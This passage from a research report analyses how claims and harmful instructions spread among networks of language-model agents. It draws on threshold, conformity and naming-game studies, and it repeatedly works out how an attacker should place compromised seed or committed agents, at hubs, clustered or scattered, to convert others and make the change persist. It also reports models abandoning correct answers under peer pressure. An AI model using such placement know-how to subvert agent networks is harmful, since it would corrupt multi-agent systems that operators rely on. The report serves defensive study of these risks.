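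With an S-shaped curve, the most efficient number of seeds per agent can be slightly above the threshold. Suppose the chance of adoption is 2%, 12%, 50%, 88% and 98% for one to five endorsing peers. The threshold is 3, but the yield per seed, f(m)/m, peaks at four seeds, with 0.22 adoptions each. It is 0.17 with three seeds and 0.02 with one. An attacker with four seeds should therefore put all of them in front of the same agents. (The curve is invented for illustration.)

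### What moves the threshold

Less plausible claims needed more endorsers.

| Model and claim | Plausible | Borderline | Implausible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, temperature of 22, 35 or 45°C | 2.1 | 5.2 | 9.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, commute of 35 minutes, 3 hours or 6 hours | 3.3 | 3.6 | 7.1 |

The source mattered as much. For a plausible temperature, Qwen2.5-3B needed 3 endorsing peers when they were described as professional meteorologists, but 9.4 when they were described as people known for spreading rumours. Mistral-7B never reached 50% with the unreliable peers. In *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, Bajaj and Tiganj (2026) also found that a group's credibility label affected models more than the group's structure did, although larger groups had more influence.

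The description of an agent's character had the largest effect on whether it adopted a claim. Agents with a credulous description adopted both plausible and implausible claims after one endorsement, while those with a hardened or sceptical description never adopted either, even when all ten peers had. Plausibility affected only the agents in between. Placing seeds together also helps an attacker only against these agents, so the best placement may depend on a sentence or two in the system prompt.

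However, the result is partly built into the description of those agents, which instructs the model to accept a claim if enough trusted peers do, unless the claim is clearly false. The experiments therefore show that a model can follow such a rule in a graded way, but not that it would wait for reinforcement from several peers without being told to.

Banerjee and Moghaddas argue that plausibility, source and character all act through one quantity, how well the claim fits what the agent already believes. For instance, when they told the model about a heat wave or a cold snap, it needed more endorsements to accept 22°C. Across 27 combinations of claim, source and character, adding a separate effect for each factor explained 92% of the variation in thresholds for Qwen2.5-3B and 80% for Mistral-7B. Measuring a deployed agent's threshold therefore requires using its actual system prompt and the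 sources and kinds of message it will encounter.

Team membership can also change how much an endorsement counts. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) gave 12 open models questions they could answer correctly alone, along with the same wrong answer from seven peers. The models switched to the wrong answer 13.3% of the time without group labels, 16.4% when the peers shared the model's arbitrary label (Blue or Green), and 4.2% when the peers had the other label. The difference between the same and other label was much smaller when the models reasoned before answering (8.0% against 4.8%). If agents discount endorsements from other teams, an instruction will cross between teams less easily, which strengthens the case for giving each team its own seeds.

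### Thirty agents on two networks

Banerjee and Moghaddas next linked 30 agents in two networks, with an average of six contacts each. One network was a ring in which every agent was linked to the three nearest agents on either side, and the other had the same number of links, placed at random. About 12% of the agents (three or four) believed the claim from the start. In each of 15 rounds, they converted the share of each undecided agent's contacts who believed the claim into a count out of ten. The agent then adopted the claim with the probability that the model gave for that count. For an agent with six contacts, one believer became roughly 2 of 10, and three became 5 of 10.

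They used a temperature of 36°C because claims of about that plausibility sometimes spread widely and sometimes died out. The table shows the share of agents that believed the claim at the end, averaged over 100 runs on each network. The last column shows the chance that a random run on the clustered network spread the claim further than a random run on the other network, counting ties as half. This is a new calculation from the published effect sizes. If the networks did not differ, the chance would be 50%.

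| Model and claim | Clustered network | Random network | Chance that the clustered run spread further |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, temperature | 0.67 | 0.43 | 68% |
| Mistral-7B, temperature | 0.83 | 0.65 | 60% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, commute | 0.62 | 0.48 | 60% |

All three differences are statistically significant, but they come from moderately plausible claims, whose spread the network can affect most. When Banerjee and Moghaddas varied plausibility on a different network that had hubs, the most plausible claims reached nearly everyone and the least plausible ones spread little.

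Like the other comparisons of clustered and random networks, this experiment does not test whether a claim spreads further when its first believers are clustered than when they are dispersed, because it picked them at random on both networks. Their contacts did not overlap more on the clustered network either, since two agents picked at random share about one contact on average on both networks (a new calculation).

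A direct test would keep the same ring and move the seeds. If three seeds sat side by side, the agent just beyond each end of the group would have three believing contacts out of six, or 5 of 10. If the seeds sat ten places apart, 18 agents would have one believing contact each, or roughly 2 of 10. Mistral-7B's threshold for 35°C was 5.2, so the two agents next to the clustered seeds would each adopt a little under half the time in the first round. The dispersed seeds could match this only if agents adopted about 5% of the time at 2 of 10. With a steep curve they probably would not, so the measurements favour clustered seeds here, but this is a prediction, not an experimental result.

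### Agreement that lasts after its cause is gone

In the network experiment, an agent that adopted the claim could not drop it. To test agents that could, Banerjee and Moghaddas measured a second curve. They told the model that it currently believed the claim and how many of its peers still did, and asked it to answer MAINTAIN or ABANDON. They then ran networks of 30 agents, some of them *committed agents*, which always promote the claim and never drop it. They raised the share of committed agents in steps from zero to 40% and then lowered it to zero again.

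As the share of committed agents rose, the others adopted the claim only once that share was substantial. As it fell, everyone kept the belief, even after the last committed agent was gone. This difference between the rising and falling paths was widest for the implausible claim of 45°C. Banerjee and Moghaddas measure it by the area between the paths, which was 0.252 for that claim and 0.067 for 22°C. The less plausible claim was harder to establish, but agents held on to it almost as firmly once their peers agreed. The difference was also widest for the implausible claim in tests with Mistral-7B and in tests about commute times.

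If a harmful instruction behaves the same way, removing the compromised agents will not end the attack, because the remaining agents will keep endorsing the instruction to one another. Clearing their memories one at a time might also fail, since each cleared agent would again see all its contacts had adopted the instruction. Clearing a whole community at once would at least remove the endorsements from inside it. Neither way of clearing memories was part of the experiment.

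However, agreement does not always last. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, had groups of 50 agents choose between two opposing opinions. Each agent saw all the others' current opinions but not its own last choice, and had no memory. On a question about gender classification, 35 committed agents tipped the group to the opinion it did not favour, and the group kept that opinion after they left. On energy sources, even 225 committed agents had only a temporary effect.

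De Marzo and colleagues explain the difference by two quantities that they fit to each model and pair of opinions. If m is the share of agents supporting the first opinion minus the share supporting the second, an agent picks the first with probability

½ (1 + tanh[β(m + h)]).

Here tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1, β is the strength of the pull towards the majority, and h is the agent's own bias. A consensus against that bias can last only if β is above 1 and the bias is small enough. When β = 2, such a consensus can last if agents in an evenly divided group would pick their favoured opinion less than about 74% of the time. When β = 3, the limit rises to about 93%. Both figures are new calculations from the formula.

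About 60% or more of the 100 opinion pairs met the condition for Gemma 3 27B and a Gemini 2.5 model, compared with about 30% for GPT-5 mini. De Marzo and colleagues compared two sizes of model in each of three families, and the larger model usually had the higher β, so more capable agents may be more prone to this lock-in.

The formula suggests that an instruction that agents strongly resist should fade once the compromised agents are gone, yet Banerjee and Moghaddas' agents kept believing in 45°C. This may be because they were told in their prompt that they already believed it, much as a saved memory would remind them, while De Marzo and colleagues' agents had no such reminder. De Marzo and colleagues' agents could also all see one another, so that experiment can't show where to place seeds.

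### Thresholds in agents and in people

Hitz, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *The amplifier effect of artificial agents in social contagion*, compared the thresholds of people and language models on the same choices. In one experiment, 277 people chose between policies for capturing carbon dioxide, and in the other, 284 people chose between messaging apps. Each option listed the percentage of the participant's friends who already supported or used it, and participants could also choose none. Hitz and colleagues then gave the same tasks to GPT-3.5-turbo and Gemini 1.5 Flash, assigning each artificial agent one participant's age, education, income and other characteristics.

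They estimated from the choices how much each feature of an option mattered. A person's threshold for an option is then

(value of choosing nothing − value of the option's other features) / value of each extra percentage point of friends.

The artificial agents generally had lower thresholds. In the policy experiment, friends' support accounted for 51% of the weight in GPT-3.5-turbo's choices and 32% in Gemini's, but only 13% in people's. Hitz and colleagues also simulated spread on 18 school friendship networks. With 1% of members as random seeds, replacing a fifth of the people with GPT-3.5-turbo agents gave policies 1.14 times as much support and apps 2.22 times as many users. All seeds were chosen at random or for having the most connections, so these simulations also don't compare clustered with dispersed seeds.

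Both models are now several generations old, and the result may not hold for other tasks. On Soffer and colleagues' questions, which have a right answer, models followed a unanimous wrong majority 13.3% of the time, and 6.7% when they reasoned first. People did so about 32% of the time in the psychologist Solomon Asch's experiments on judging the length of lines. The questions differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that models conform less than people, contrary to the earlier result.

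The same model can have very different thresholds for changing its answer under peer pressure. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2025), in *When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure*, asked Gemini 1.5 Flash yes-or-no questions on topics such as green energy, reminded it of an earlier answer, and told it how many of ten peers disagreed. The share of peers who had to disagree before Gemini changed its answer half the time ranged from 62% to 93%, depending on the type of question and on whether the earlier answer was yes or no. GPT-4o-mini changed its answer when only a minority disagreed. Because thresholds depend on both the model and the task, it is too general to conclude that agents have lower thresholds than people.

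### When nobody counts the endorsers for the agent

Banerjee and Moghaddas told their agents how many peers had accepted a claim. In many real networks, an agent would have to work out this number from separate messages, and it might miscount or not count at all.

Hu and Qu (2026), in *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, tested six small models, including the two that Banerjee and Moghaddas used. After a model answered a question correctly, they showed it six lines asserting the same wrong answer and asked again. The models switched 66.5% of the time when the lines had no named source, and 79.4% when the lines were attributed to a panel of experts. A plain request to double-check changed only 10.3% of answers.

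In a smaller test with two of the models, one named speaker changed 51% of correct answers and six changed 63%. These models fail the first-step test, so an attacker would do better to spread the seeds out. A single unattributed line changed 92% of correct answers, so one compromised agent may be enough if its messages arrive without a name. Hu and Qu's models were not told to wait for enough trusted peers, which may be why their curve differs so much.

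Reinforcement can also disappear if agents hear from one contact at a time. In *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, Dhayalkar (2026) measured how eight small models, again including both of Banerjee and Moghaddas' models, revised their confidence in a claim after seeing one peer's confidence. In simulations of 10,000 agents based on these measurements, the network's connectivity explained almost none of the variation in the final average belief. When up to 10% of agents were committed, that average moved by at most 0.15 on a 0-to-1 scale, though the committed agents often prevented the others from agreeing. In groups of 12 real agents, changing the network moved the final belief in false claims by at most 0.11, while changing the model moved it by up to 0.82.

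Dhayalkar's agents saw endorsements one at a time and carried forward only a confidence figure, with no record of who had endorsed the claim. Such an agent cannot tell that a second contact agrees with the first, so seeds that share contacts spread the claim little further than seeds that don't. An agent that reads everyone's messages in a shared channel is closer to Banerjee and Moghaddas' set-up.

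Experiments with weather and commuting claims also don't test whether agents might refuse a harmful instruction. Magistrali and Shani (2026), in *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together*, use a task closer to a real attack, in which agents decide whether to escalate or dismiss security alerts and a committed minority always argues for dismissal. Even without that minority, two alerts that agents judged similarly when alone led to sharply different results once the agents interacted, so testing each agent alone would have missed the difference.

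## Language-model agents deciding whether to share a post

Tests of single agents can still predict how a network of agents will behave if each test shows the agent what it would see in the network. Baumann and Starnini tried this with 1,000 simulated social media users, all running Mistral 7B, one of the two small models that Banerjee and Moghaddas used. Each agent decided whether to share a political post, knowing only how many of its contacts had shared it. Baumann and Starnini first measured this decision in isolation and used the results to predict how far the post would spread. They then let the agents interact to check the prediction.

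The agents decided whether to share four posts: "Migration must be limited", "Migration must be stopped", "The police should be defunded" and "Everybody should have the right to own a gun". None of these is a harmful instruction, but the agents shared some much more readily than others.

### A response with two inputs

The *response function* f(m, k) is the chance that an agent with k contacts shares the post when m of them have shared it. To measure it, Baumann and Starnini told the model that it was a user trying to maximise engagement, showed it the post, and said that m of the k peers it followed supported the post. The model had to answer yes or no. They asked 200 times for each combination of m and k, so the standard error of f is at most 0.035. Because some agents in their networks had as many as 155 contacts, covering every combination took about two million queries per post.

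Earlier threshold models need only one input, either the count m under the r-threshold rule or the fraction m/k under a fractional threshold like the one Ou and colleagues used.

Mistral 7B agents with more contacts needed more of them to have shared a post before sharing it themselves, but a smaller fraction. When two of an agent's 10 contacts had shared a post, the agent almost never did. When 20 of 100 had, it shared with a probability between 0.20 and 0.94, depending on the post, so the agents didn't follow a fixed-fraction rule. They didn't follow a fixed-count rule either, because two sharers were nearly always enough for an agent with only two contacts but almost never enough for one with 10.

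| Post | Chance of sharing, one of two contacts | Chance of sharing, one of three contacts | Sharers needed for an even chance, 20 contacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Migration limited | 0.41 | 0.20 | 5.8 |
| Migration stopped | 0.04 | 0.02 | 6.8 |
| Police defunded | 0.69 | 0.23 | 6.4 |
| Right to own a gun | 1.00 | 0.82 | 5.6 |

The wording of the post matters most to agents with few contacts. With 20 contacts, all four posts need about six or seven sharers. The wide range for 20 sharers among 100 is compatible with this, because on a steep S-shaped curve a small shift in the threshold can greatly change the chance of sharing at a given number of sharers.

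The number of compromised agents an attacker needs to convert a target therefore depends on how many other contacts the target has. Somebody who tested agents with two contacts and concluded that r = 2 would greatly overestimate what two compromised agents can do to an agent with ten contacts. However, the prompt told each agent its number of contacts, k. An agent that sees endorsements, but not how many contacts have stayed silent, cannot respond to the fraction that endorsed.

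Other experiments find that group size changes how language models respond to one another. In *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024) had agents choose between two arbitrary options after seeing everyone else's choice. Most of the models, which are now old, were less inclined to follow the majority in large groups. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2026) finds that interaction can magnify a model's biases or overturn its preferences, and that these effects don't change in proportion to group size.

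### Two seeds on one agent

Two seeds do better on the same agent only if f(2, k) > 2f(1, k), so the result of the first-step test may now differ with k. The table gives 2f(1, k), newly calculated from the published figures.

| Post | Agents with two contacts | Agents with three contacts |
|---|---|---|
| Migration limited | 0.82 | 0.40 |
| Migration stopped | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Police defunded | 1.38 | 0.46 |
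| Right to own a gun | 2.00 | 1.64 |

Because no probability exceeds 1, concentrating two seeds on one agent can't produce more sharing at the first step than spreading them across two agents for the gun post in either column, or for the police post when agents have two contacts. Concentrating them does produce more sharing at that step for both migration posts when agents have two contacts, because f(2, 2) is close to 1.

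With three contacts, the comparison needs f(2, 3), the chance that an agent shares the post when two of its three contacts have. Baumann and Starnini don't tabulate this value, but their other figures give a lower limit for "Migration must be limited". They report that agents with three to five contacts reach an even chance of sharing when between 37% and 46% of their contacts have shared. For an agent with three contacts, the chance is 0.20 when one third have shared. A straight line from that point can reach 0.5 by 46% only if it reaches about 0.95 or higher at two thirds, even after allowing for rounding. So f(2, 3) is at least about 0.95, far above the 0.40 required for concentration to win. For "Migration must be stopped", concentration wins if f(2, 3) is above 0.04, and for the police post, if it is above 0.46.

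These figures treat the two exposures as one decision. In the network simulations, an agent decided again at each new count, even if two contacts shared in the same round. Its chance of having shared by the time m contacts have done so is

F(m, k) = 1 − (1 − f(1, k)) × (1 − f(2, k)) × … × (1 − f(m, k)).

Repeated decisions can make an agent more likely to share eventually. An agent with a 10% chance of sharing at each of five successive counts has a 41% chance of having shared by the fifth. Repeated decisions also make the first-step test easier to pass, since F(2, k) > 2F(1, k) requires only that f(2, k) exceed f(1, k)/(1 − f(1, k)). For agents with three contacts, the value f(2, k) must exceed falls from 0.40 to 0.25 for "Migration must be limited" and from 0.46 to 0.30 for the police post, but the gun post still fails the test.

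Baumann and Starnini show that this process is equivalent to each agent drawing a hidden threshold once, where F(m, k) is the probability that the threshold is m or lower. These thresholds cluster together, unlike those in the linear threshold model. Among agents with three contacts, about 20% need one contact to share the post "Migration must be limited" before they share it, and 76% need two.

### When the first step misleads

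Concentrated seeds may not spread a post further in the end, even if they pass the first-step test by a wide margin. For example, suppose an attacker uses two seeds to spread the post "Migration must be limited" among closed teams of four, where each agent is linked to the other three. The seeds convert an average of 1.9 agents in the first step if they are in the same team, and 1.2 if they are in separate teams.

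The team with two seeds then has nobody left to convert, and its total stays at 2.0. A lone seed converts at least one of its three teammates with probability 1 − 0.8³, or 49%, and that convert and the seed together nearly always bring in the other two. Two separate seeds therefore end with 2.9 converts on average. The same happens with the police post, whatever f(2, 3) is, and with the gun post, where separate seeds convert 6.0 agents and concentrated seeds 2.0. For "Migration must be stopped", a lone seed gets started in only 6% of teams, so two separate seeds convert at most 0.35 agents. Concentrated seeds beat that if f(2, 3) is above about 0.1. (These are new calculations, and they assume that an agent shares once all three of its contacts have.)

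The advantage of separate seeds should disappear in larger teams. In a closed team of 21, every agent has 20 contacts, and about six of them must share the post before the agent has an even chance of sharing it too. One seed per team would probably convert nobody, while six or seven in the same team could convert most of it. With the same model and post, an attacker might do best to scatter seeds among small teams but concentrate them in a large one.

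### Predicting the tipping point

Baumann and Starnini ran their agents on three kinds of network. Two had links placed at random, with an average of two or five contacts per agent. In the third, each new agent linked to three existing ones, favoring those that already had many links, so agents had about six contacts on average and a few became large hubs. The seeds were a random fraction of the agents, and agents never took back a shared post. For each post, network and seed fraction, they ran 100 cascades in which the model made every decision.

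They also predicted the results by simulating the cascades with random draws from f(m, k) in place of the model. A second set of predictions came from a *mean-field theory*, a set of equations that gives each of an agent's contacts the same average probability of having shared the post. The table shows the mean-field predictions for the *tipping seed*, the fraction of agents that must be seeds before half the network shares the post.

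| Post | Random, two contacts on average | Random, five contacts on average | Network with hubs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Migration limited | 21.4% | 10.2% | 6.1% |
| Migration stopped | not reached by 30% | 21.1% | 13.3% |
| Police defunded | 18.7% | 13.5% | 9.9% |
| Right to own a gun | 1.6% | 5.8% | 4.4% |

The full runs closely matched both predictions, including the tipping points. The police post spread slightly earlier than predicted, and "Migration must be limited" did too, by a smaller margin. Close agreement is expected because the agents had no memory and saw only m and k, so f should describe them completely. A small error in f matters most near a tipping point, where it can decide whether the post spreads at all.

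The sparsest network was the easiest to tip with the gun post and the hardest to tip with the other posts. On that network, each agent that has just shared the gun post brings in an average of 0.79 more agents through single exposures, compared with 0.03 to 0.33 for the other posts. Chains die out when this average is below 1, but at 0.79 each agent converted by a seed still leads to about 4.8 converts in total, including itself, compared with at most 1.5 for the other posts (a new calculation). Sixteen scattered seeds among 1,000 agents are therefore enough to tip the network with very little reinforcement.

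### What happens if the number of contacts is ignored

Baumann and Starnini repeated the predictions with a single curve that depended only on the fraction of contacts that had shared. They made this curve by averaging the curves measured for each number of contacts in the network. Across the twelve combinations of post and network, the predicted final spread was off by an average of 14% of all agents. The error was largest on the network with hubs, where it reached 36% for "Migration must be stopped".

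The averaged curve predicted that 1% of agents or fewer would be enough to tip that network, but under the measured response it took 4% to 13%. The average gave each number of contacts equal weight, so agents with ten or more contacts, who respond to smaller fractions of their contacts, made up 94% of the curve but only 11% of the network. Weighting the curves by how common each number of contacts was reduced the average error to 9%, and weighting them by how often a cascade would reach agents with that many contacts reduced it to 8%.

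The averaged curve can understate the danger as well as exaggerate it, and an operator might accept only the exaggeration. For the gun post on the sparsest network, the curve put the chance of sharing at 0.45 when a third of an agent's contacts had shared, but the measured value, f(1, 3), was 0.82. The cascade reached more agents than the curve predicted, by up to half of all agents.

Predictions were even worse when they relied on responses measured in one large group. Baumann and Starnini applied the curve for agents with 155 contacts to every agent. Using the fraction of contacts who had shared the post, they predicted that seeding 0.5% of agents would tip every network, but using the number of contacts, they predicted almost no spread beyond the seeds. A test of agents in one company-wide channel could therefore greatly overestimate or underestimate spread among the same agents in small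 teams.

### Other models and other content

Mistral 7B is a small and fairly old model, but newer models also respond differently to a second endorsement depending on the content. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (Rajasekaran and Vasileiou, 2026) tested six models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. The models chose a word to complete a sentence, first alone and then after reading that other participants had all chosen a word the model favoured less. The table shows how many percentage points more often the models chose that word after reading the others' answers. These averages are newly calculated from the results for the five models other than Gemini 4 Argon.

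| The participants' word | One participant | Two participants |
|---|---|---|
| One the model often wrote unprompted | 22 | 39 |
| One it never wrote, close in meaning to its favourite | 9 | 25 |
| One it never wrote, somewhat similar | 5 | 23 |
| One it never wrote, very different | 0 | 0 |

Because the models sometimes chose the word unprompted, the first-step test here is whether the second figure is more than twice the first. Words the model already used narrowly fail, since the second figure is 39 and twice the first is 44. Less natural words pass, which resembles the difference between the gun post and "Migration must be limited". Very different words had almost no effect even with ten participants, so the location of the seeds may not matter for content like that. All the participants agreed in this experiment, so it gives f(1, 1) and f(2, 2) but doesn't show what effect two endorsers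 would have among ten contacts.

How much a peer sways an agent also depends on the agent's model. Laustsen, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models*, had seven open models reconsider a yes-or-no judgement after reading one peer's opposing answer and explanation. They scored influence from 0 to 1 by how far the model's answers moved towards the peer's. In a sarcasm task, average influence was 0.89 for Gemma 27B and 0.28 for GPT-OSS 20B. Across their main comparisons, influence varied more with the model receiving the message than with the one sending it. Describing a network that mixes models would therefore require a separate response function for each model.

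### A simulation that moves the seeds

Baumann and Starnini chose all their seeds at random, so their results don't show whether clustered seeds would have done better. Random seeds reinforce each other only by chance. On the network with an average of five contacts, "Migration must be limited" tips when about 102 of the 1,000 agents are seeds. With that many seeds, only about 8% of agents with five contacts have two or more seeds among those contacts (calculated for this report). Clustering could give a few agents two or more seed contacts with far fewer seeds, but the cascade might then stop at the edge of their community.

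A simulation could test this using the measured response, without querying the model again, because the response covers every number of contacts up to 155 that occurred in the networks. It could divide 1,000 agents into 50 communities of 20 and give each agent ten contacts, so that there are no hubs. Each run would use the same network and the same number of seeds, but place the seeds in one community, in small groups in several communities, or in as many communities as possible. Each time an agent saw a new sharer, the simulation would draw its decision from f(m, 10). The outcome would be the average number of agents that end up sharing.

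The number of seeds should range from two, which will probably fail wherever they are placed, to well above the number an agent with ten contacts needs before it shares the post. The share of links that leave each community should range from none to as many as in a random network. Repeating the experiment with smaller communities and three contacts per agent would test whether scattered seeds spread the post further than clustered ones in small teams.

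Two earlier papers could serve as templates. *Cascading Dynamics in Modular Networks* (2008) simulates agents with a fixed count threshold in networks with communities, and only its threshold rule would need replacing. *Degree-targeted cascades in modular, degree-heterogeneous networks* (2020) varies how many contacts the seeds have, which would help separate the effect of hubs from that of clustering. Both papers also predict the spread with equations, but direct simulation is safer here because Baumann and Starnini warn that their own equations lose accuracy when an agent's contacts are often linked to each other.

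The simulation could also show that placement makes little difference. Moharrami and colleagues found that communities barely affect the final spread in their model when there are few seeds. But in their model, one adopter is enough to convert an agent with four or fewer contacts, and Mistral 7B behaves this way only for some posts.

A harmful instruction would need its own measurement of f. The silent contacts in Baumann and Starnini's prompt had not objected to the post, whereas real agents might warn one another. The effect of such warnings is hard to predict, because Soffer and colleagues cite some experiments in which a peer who gave the right answer made models conform less and others in which such a peer made them conform more. The measurement would also have to treat refusals differently from Baumann and Starnini, who asked again when the model declined to take a position and, after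 five such answers, chose yes or no at random. Under that rule, an agent that refused a harmful instruction every time would still pass it on in half of the runs.

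## Persistent agents placed at hubs, at random or at the edge

An attacker may want agents to replace a practice they already share, such as which source they check first. This is harder than getting them to share a new post, because the agents keep reinforcing the old practice in one another. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, 2026) measures how many committed agents are needed to replace a shared practice, and how that number depends on whether the committed agents are hubs, randomly chosen agents or agents with few contacts.

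### The naming game with recorded answers

In the naming game, two linked agents each choose a word without seeing the other's choice. Both gain points if the words match and lose a smaller number if they don't. There is no reward for agreement across the whole population, but repeated play in pairs usually leads everyone to the same word. *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024) used the game to study language-model agents in populations where any agent could meet any other. Passaro and colleagues put such agents on networks.

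Their agents choose between two words, such as "tall" and "short", and remember their last five interactions. Each interaction has four possible outcomes, so an agent can be in any of 1,365 memory states, including those with fewer than five interactions. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* had already recorded how likely four models, all now old, were to choose each word in every state (Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o, QwQ-32B and Phi-4). A simulated agent draws its word from these recorded probabilities, so no language model has to run. This made it practical to simulate populations of up to 100,000 agents. Simulations using the recorded probabilities had closely matched live runs.

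### How many committed agents it takes

To test committed agents, Passaro and colleagues used networks of 10,000 agents. They filled every ordinary agent's memory with successful uses of one word and had the committed agents always say the other. They ran 200 simulations for each share of committed agents they tried. The *critical fraction* is the smallest share that makes the population switch words in at least half of the runs.

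On the most unequal network tested, agents had between 4 and 100 contacts. About half had 4 or 5, and 2.5% had 36 or more. On a more even network, 84% had 4 or 5. The table shows the median critical fraction across 88 combinations of model, word pair and direction of change.

| Position of the committed agents | Most unequal network | More even network |
|---|---|---|
| Agents with the most contacts | 2.6% | 6.4% |
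| Random agents | 16.0% | 12.8% |
| Agents with the fewest contacts | 34.9% | 15.4% |

On the most unequal network, the median case therefore takes 260 committed agents when they are placed at the hubs, 1,600 at random or 3,490 at the edge. In every combination, placement at the hubs took no more committed agents than random placement, and random placement took no more than placement at the edge. For comparison, *Committed activists and the reshaping of status-quo social consensus* (2015) gives a critical fraction of about 10% for agents that follow simple fixed rules and can all meet one another.

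### Why hubs need so few

In the main version of the simulation, each step picks a random link and the two agents it connects play. A committed agent with 55 contacts therefore plays, and can promote its word, about 13 times as often as one with four or five.

This suggests counting links instead of agents. Every link has two ends, so an agent with 55 contacts has 55 link ends. At the median critical fractions, the committed agents have about 16% of all link ends if they are hubs or random agents, and 17% if they are at the edge. These percentages are new calculations from the published distribution of contacts. An ordinary agent therefore meets a committed partner about one time in six, wherever the committed agents are.

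Ordinary agents also get about the same amount of reinforcement in all three cases. Links in these networks are random, so an ordinary agent with six contacts has about a one-in-four chance of having at least two that are committed. Two typical hubs share fewer than one contact on average, so the hubs' advantage here seems to come from reaching more agents rather than from being close together.

The share of link ends is only a rough guide, though. For QwQ and the words "wife" and "husband", the critical fractions in the easier direction were 7.0% at hubs, 21.8% at random and 39.0% at the edge, or about 29%, 22% and 19% of link ends. Placement at hubs still took the fewest agents, but those agents had to hold the largest share of link ends, so hubs had no advantage beyond their greater number of links.

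Placing persistent agents at hubs might work better if agents knew who was speaking. In the naming game, agents remember words but not the names or positions of their partners. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Social Networks of LLM Agents* that language-model agents have limited attention and concentrate on the most prominent sources. If so, a hub would have more influence than its number of links alone would give it.

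Live agents give a similar ranking in very small groups. Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, put one persistent agent in groups of six. At the centre of a star, where the others could communicate only through it, the agent misled them about twice as often as in a group where everyone was linked. It was least effective at the edge of the star. Well-connected seeds also did well in most of Ou and colleagues' simulations on human networks.

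### When the model matters more than the position

A model's bias towards one of two words can matter far more than where the committed agents are placed. With QwQ and the words "young" and "old", replacing one word required 97.7% of agents to be committed when they were placed at the hubs, and 100% when they were placed at the edge. Replacing the other word required less than 0.1% at the hubs and 0.2% at the edge. For two more word pairs, QwQ agents were almost impossible to switch in one direction. Choosing good positions would therefore help an attacker little if the model is strongly biased for or against the word being promoted.

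Llama is the main exception to the ranking of positions. When the committed agents promoted the word Llama preferred, between 1 and 32 of them were enough to overturn the starting agreement for six of the eleven word pairs. These numbers are below the resolution of the measurements, so statistical tests could not confirm a difference between positions. For two other pairs, the starting agreement collapsed without any committed agents.

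With committed agents at random positions, GPT-4o and Phi-4 were easier to change on sparse networks than when all agents could meet, while Llama was harder to change. Replacing Phi-4's preferred word required a median of 13% of agents to be committed when each agent had four contacts, and 29% when all agents could meet. For Llama, the figures were 31% and 24%. Testing agents in one fully connected group could therefore make them look either safer or more vulnerable than they would be on a sparse network. It also couldn't reveal any effect of position, because every agent in such a group has the same contacts.

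### A study in which the network hardly mattered

In Dhayalkar's simulations, by contrast, connectivity explained almost nothing about where beliefs ended up. The simulations were based on 73,080 measurements of how models revise their confidence in a claim. The measurements covered 45 claims, seven confidence levels each for the model and its peer, and four wordings of the peer's message, plus controls with no peer. The simulations ran for 30 rounds on 27 networks, and each agent heard from one random contact per round.

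The models' own tendencies explain why the network mattered so little. Many models drifted in one direction whatever their peers believed. With the two smallest models, a population that began with an average confidence of 30% ended at the same level as one that began at 70%. Models also moved away from their peer's view in 5% to 24% of exchanges with a clear disagreement, depending on the model. A small drift in each exchange adds up over 30 rounds on any of the networks.

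Committed agents in these simulations always stated 95% confidence in the claim. Raising their share from zero to 10% reduced the proportion of runs that reached agreement from 91% to 17% for Qwen2.5-3B, and from 100% to zero for Llama-3.1-8B. But the average belief moved little, so the committed agents prevented agreement without persuading the others of the claim. That would frustrate an attacker who wants agents to take a particular action, but it might suit one who only wants to stop a team from deciding.

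### How far the two studies conflict

Much of the conflict arises because the studies varied different things. Passaro and colleagues' fractions of 3%, 16% and 35% all come from the same kind of network with the same connectivity, so neither factor explains the differences between them. Dhayalkar varied the network and the share of committed agents, but does not report where those agents were placed. The title *Network Topology Does Not Matter* is therefore too broad if topology includes the positions of particular agents.

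The studies agree that the network rarely changed which word won the naming game when there were no committed agents. In 40 of the 42 combinations of model and word pair that always reached agreement, the same word won most runs on every network. The network mostly affected speed, and agreement took up to twelve times as long on the sparsest one. Both exceptions involved GPT-4o. In one, "she" won every run when all 10,000 agents could meet, but "he" won 95% of runs when each agent had four contacts.

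The results for committed agents also conflict less than they seem to. Dhayalkar made at most 10% of agents committed, which is below the 16% needed with random placement in Passaro and colleagues' median case. The largest shift in average belief that Dhayalkar found, 0.15, might also not count as a change at all in the naming game, where the whole population has to switch words.

Even so, differences between the tasks could cause a real disagreement between the findings. Agents in the naming game earn points for matching their partners, and neither word is correct. Dhayalkar asked for calibrated estimates about claims, many of which were plainly true or false. Agents in the naming game also remember five interactions, so several meetings with committed partners can have a combined effect, while Dhayalkar's agents carry forward only one confidence figure. Dhayalkar's models are also smaller,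 with at most nine billion parameters, compared with 70 billion for Llama and 32 billion for QwQ.

Since all these things changed at once, we can't tell which matters. Putting committed agents at hubs in Dhayalkar's simulations would be a fairly easy way to find out whether position matters for beliefs as well as conventions. Until somebody does this, the naming game is probably the better guide when agents benefit from doing the same thing, such as using a shared tool. Dhayalkar's results are more relevant when each agent judges a claim on its merits.

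Abedini and colleagues found that a simple averaging model closely tracked the beliefs of their live agents, whereas Dhayalkar found that averaging could predict the wrong final belief. Abedini and colleagues' averaging model also pulls each agent back towards its first opinion, which may account for some of the difference. They also used newer and larger language models, including Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 mini.

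### Networks with communities

The results show that position matters, but neither study tests whether committed agents do more harm in one team or spread across several. Passaro and colleagues' networks have random links and no built-in communities, and positions in them differ only in the number of contacts.

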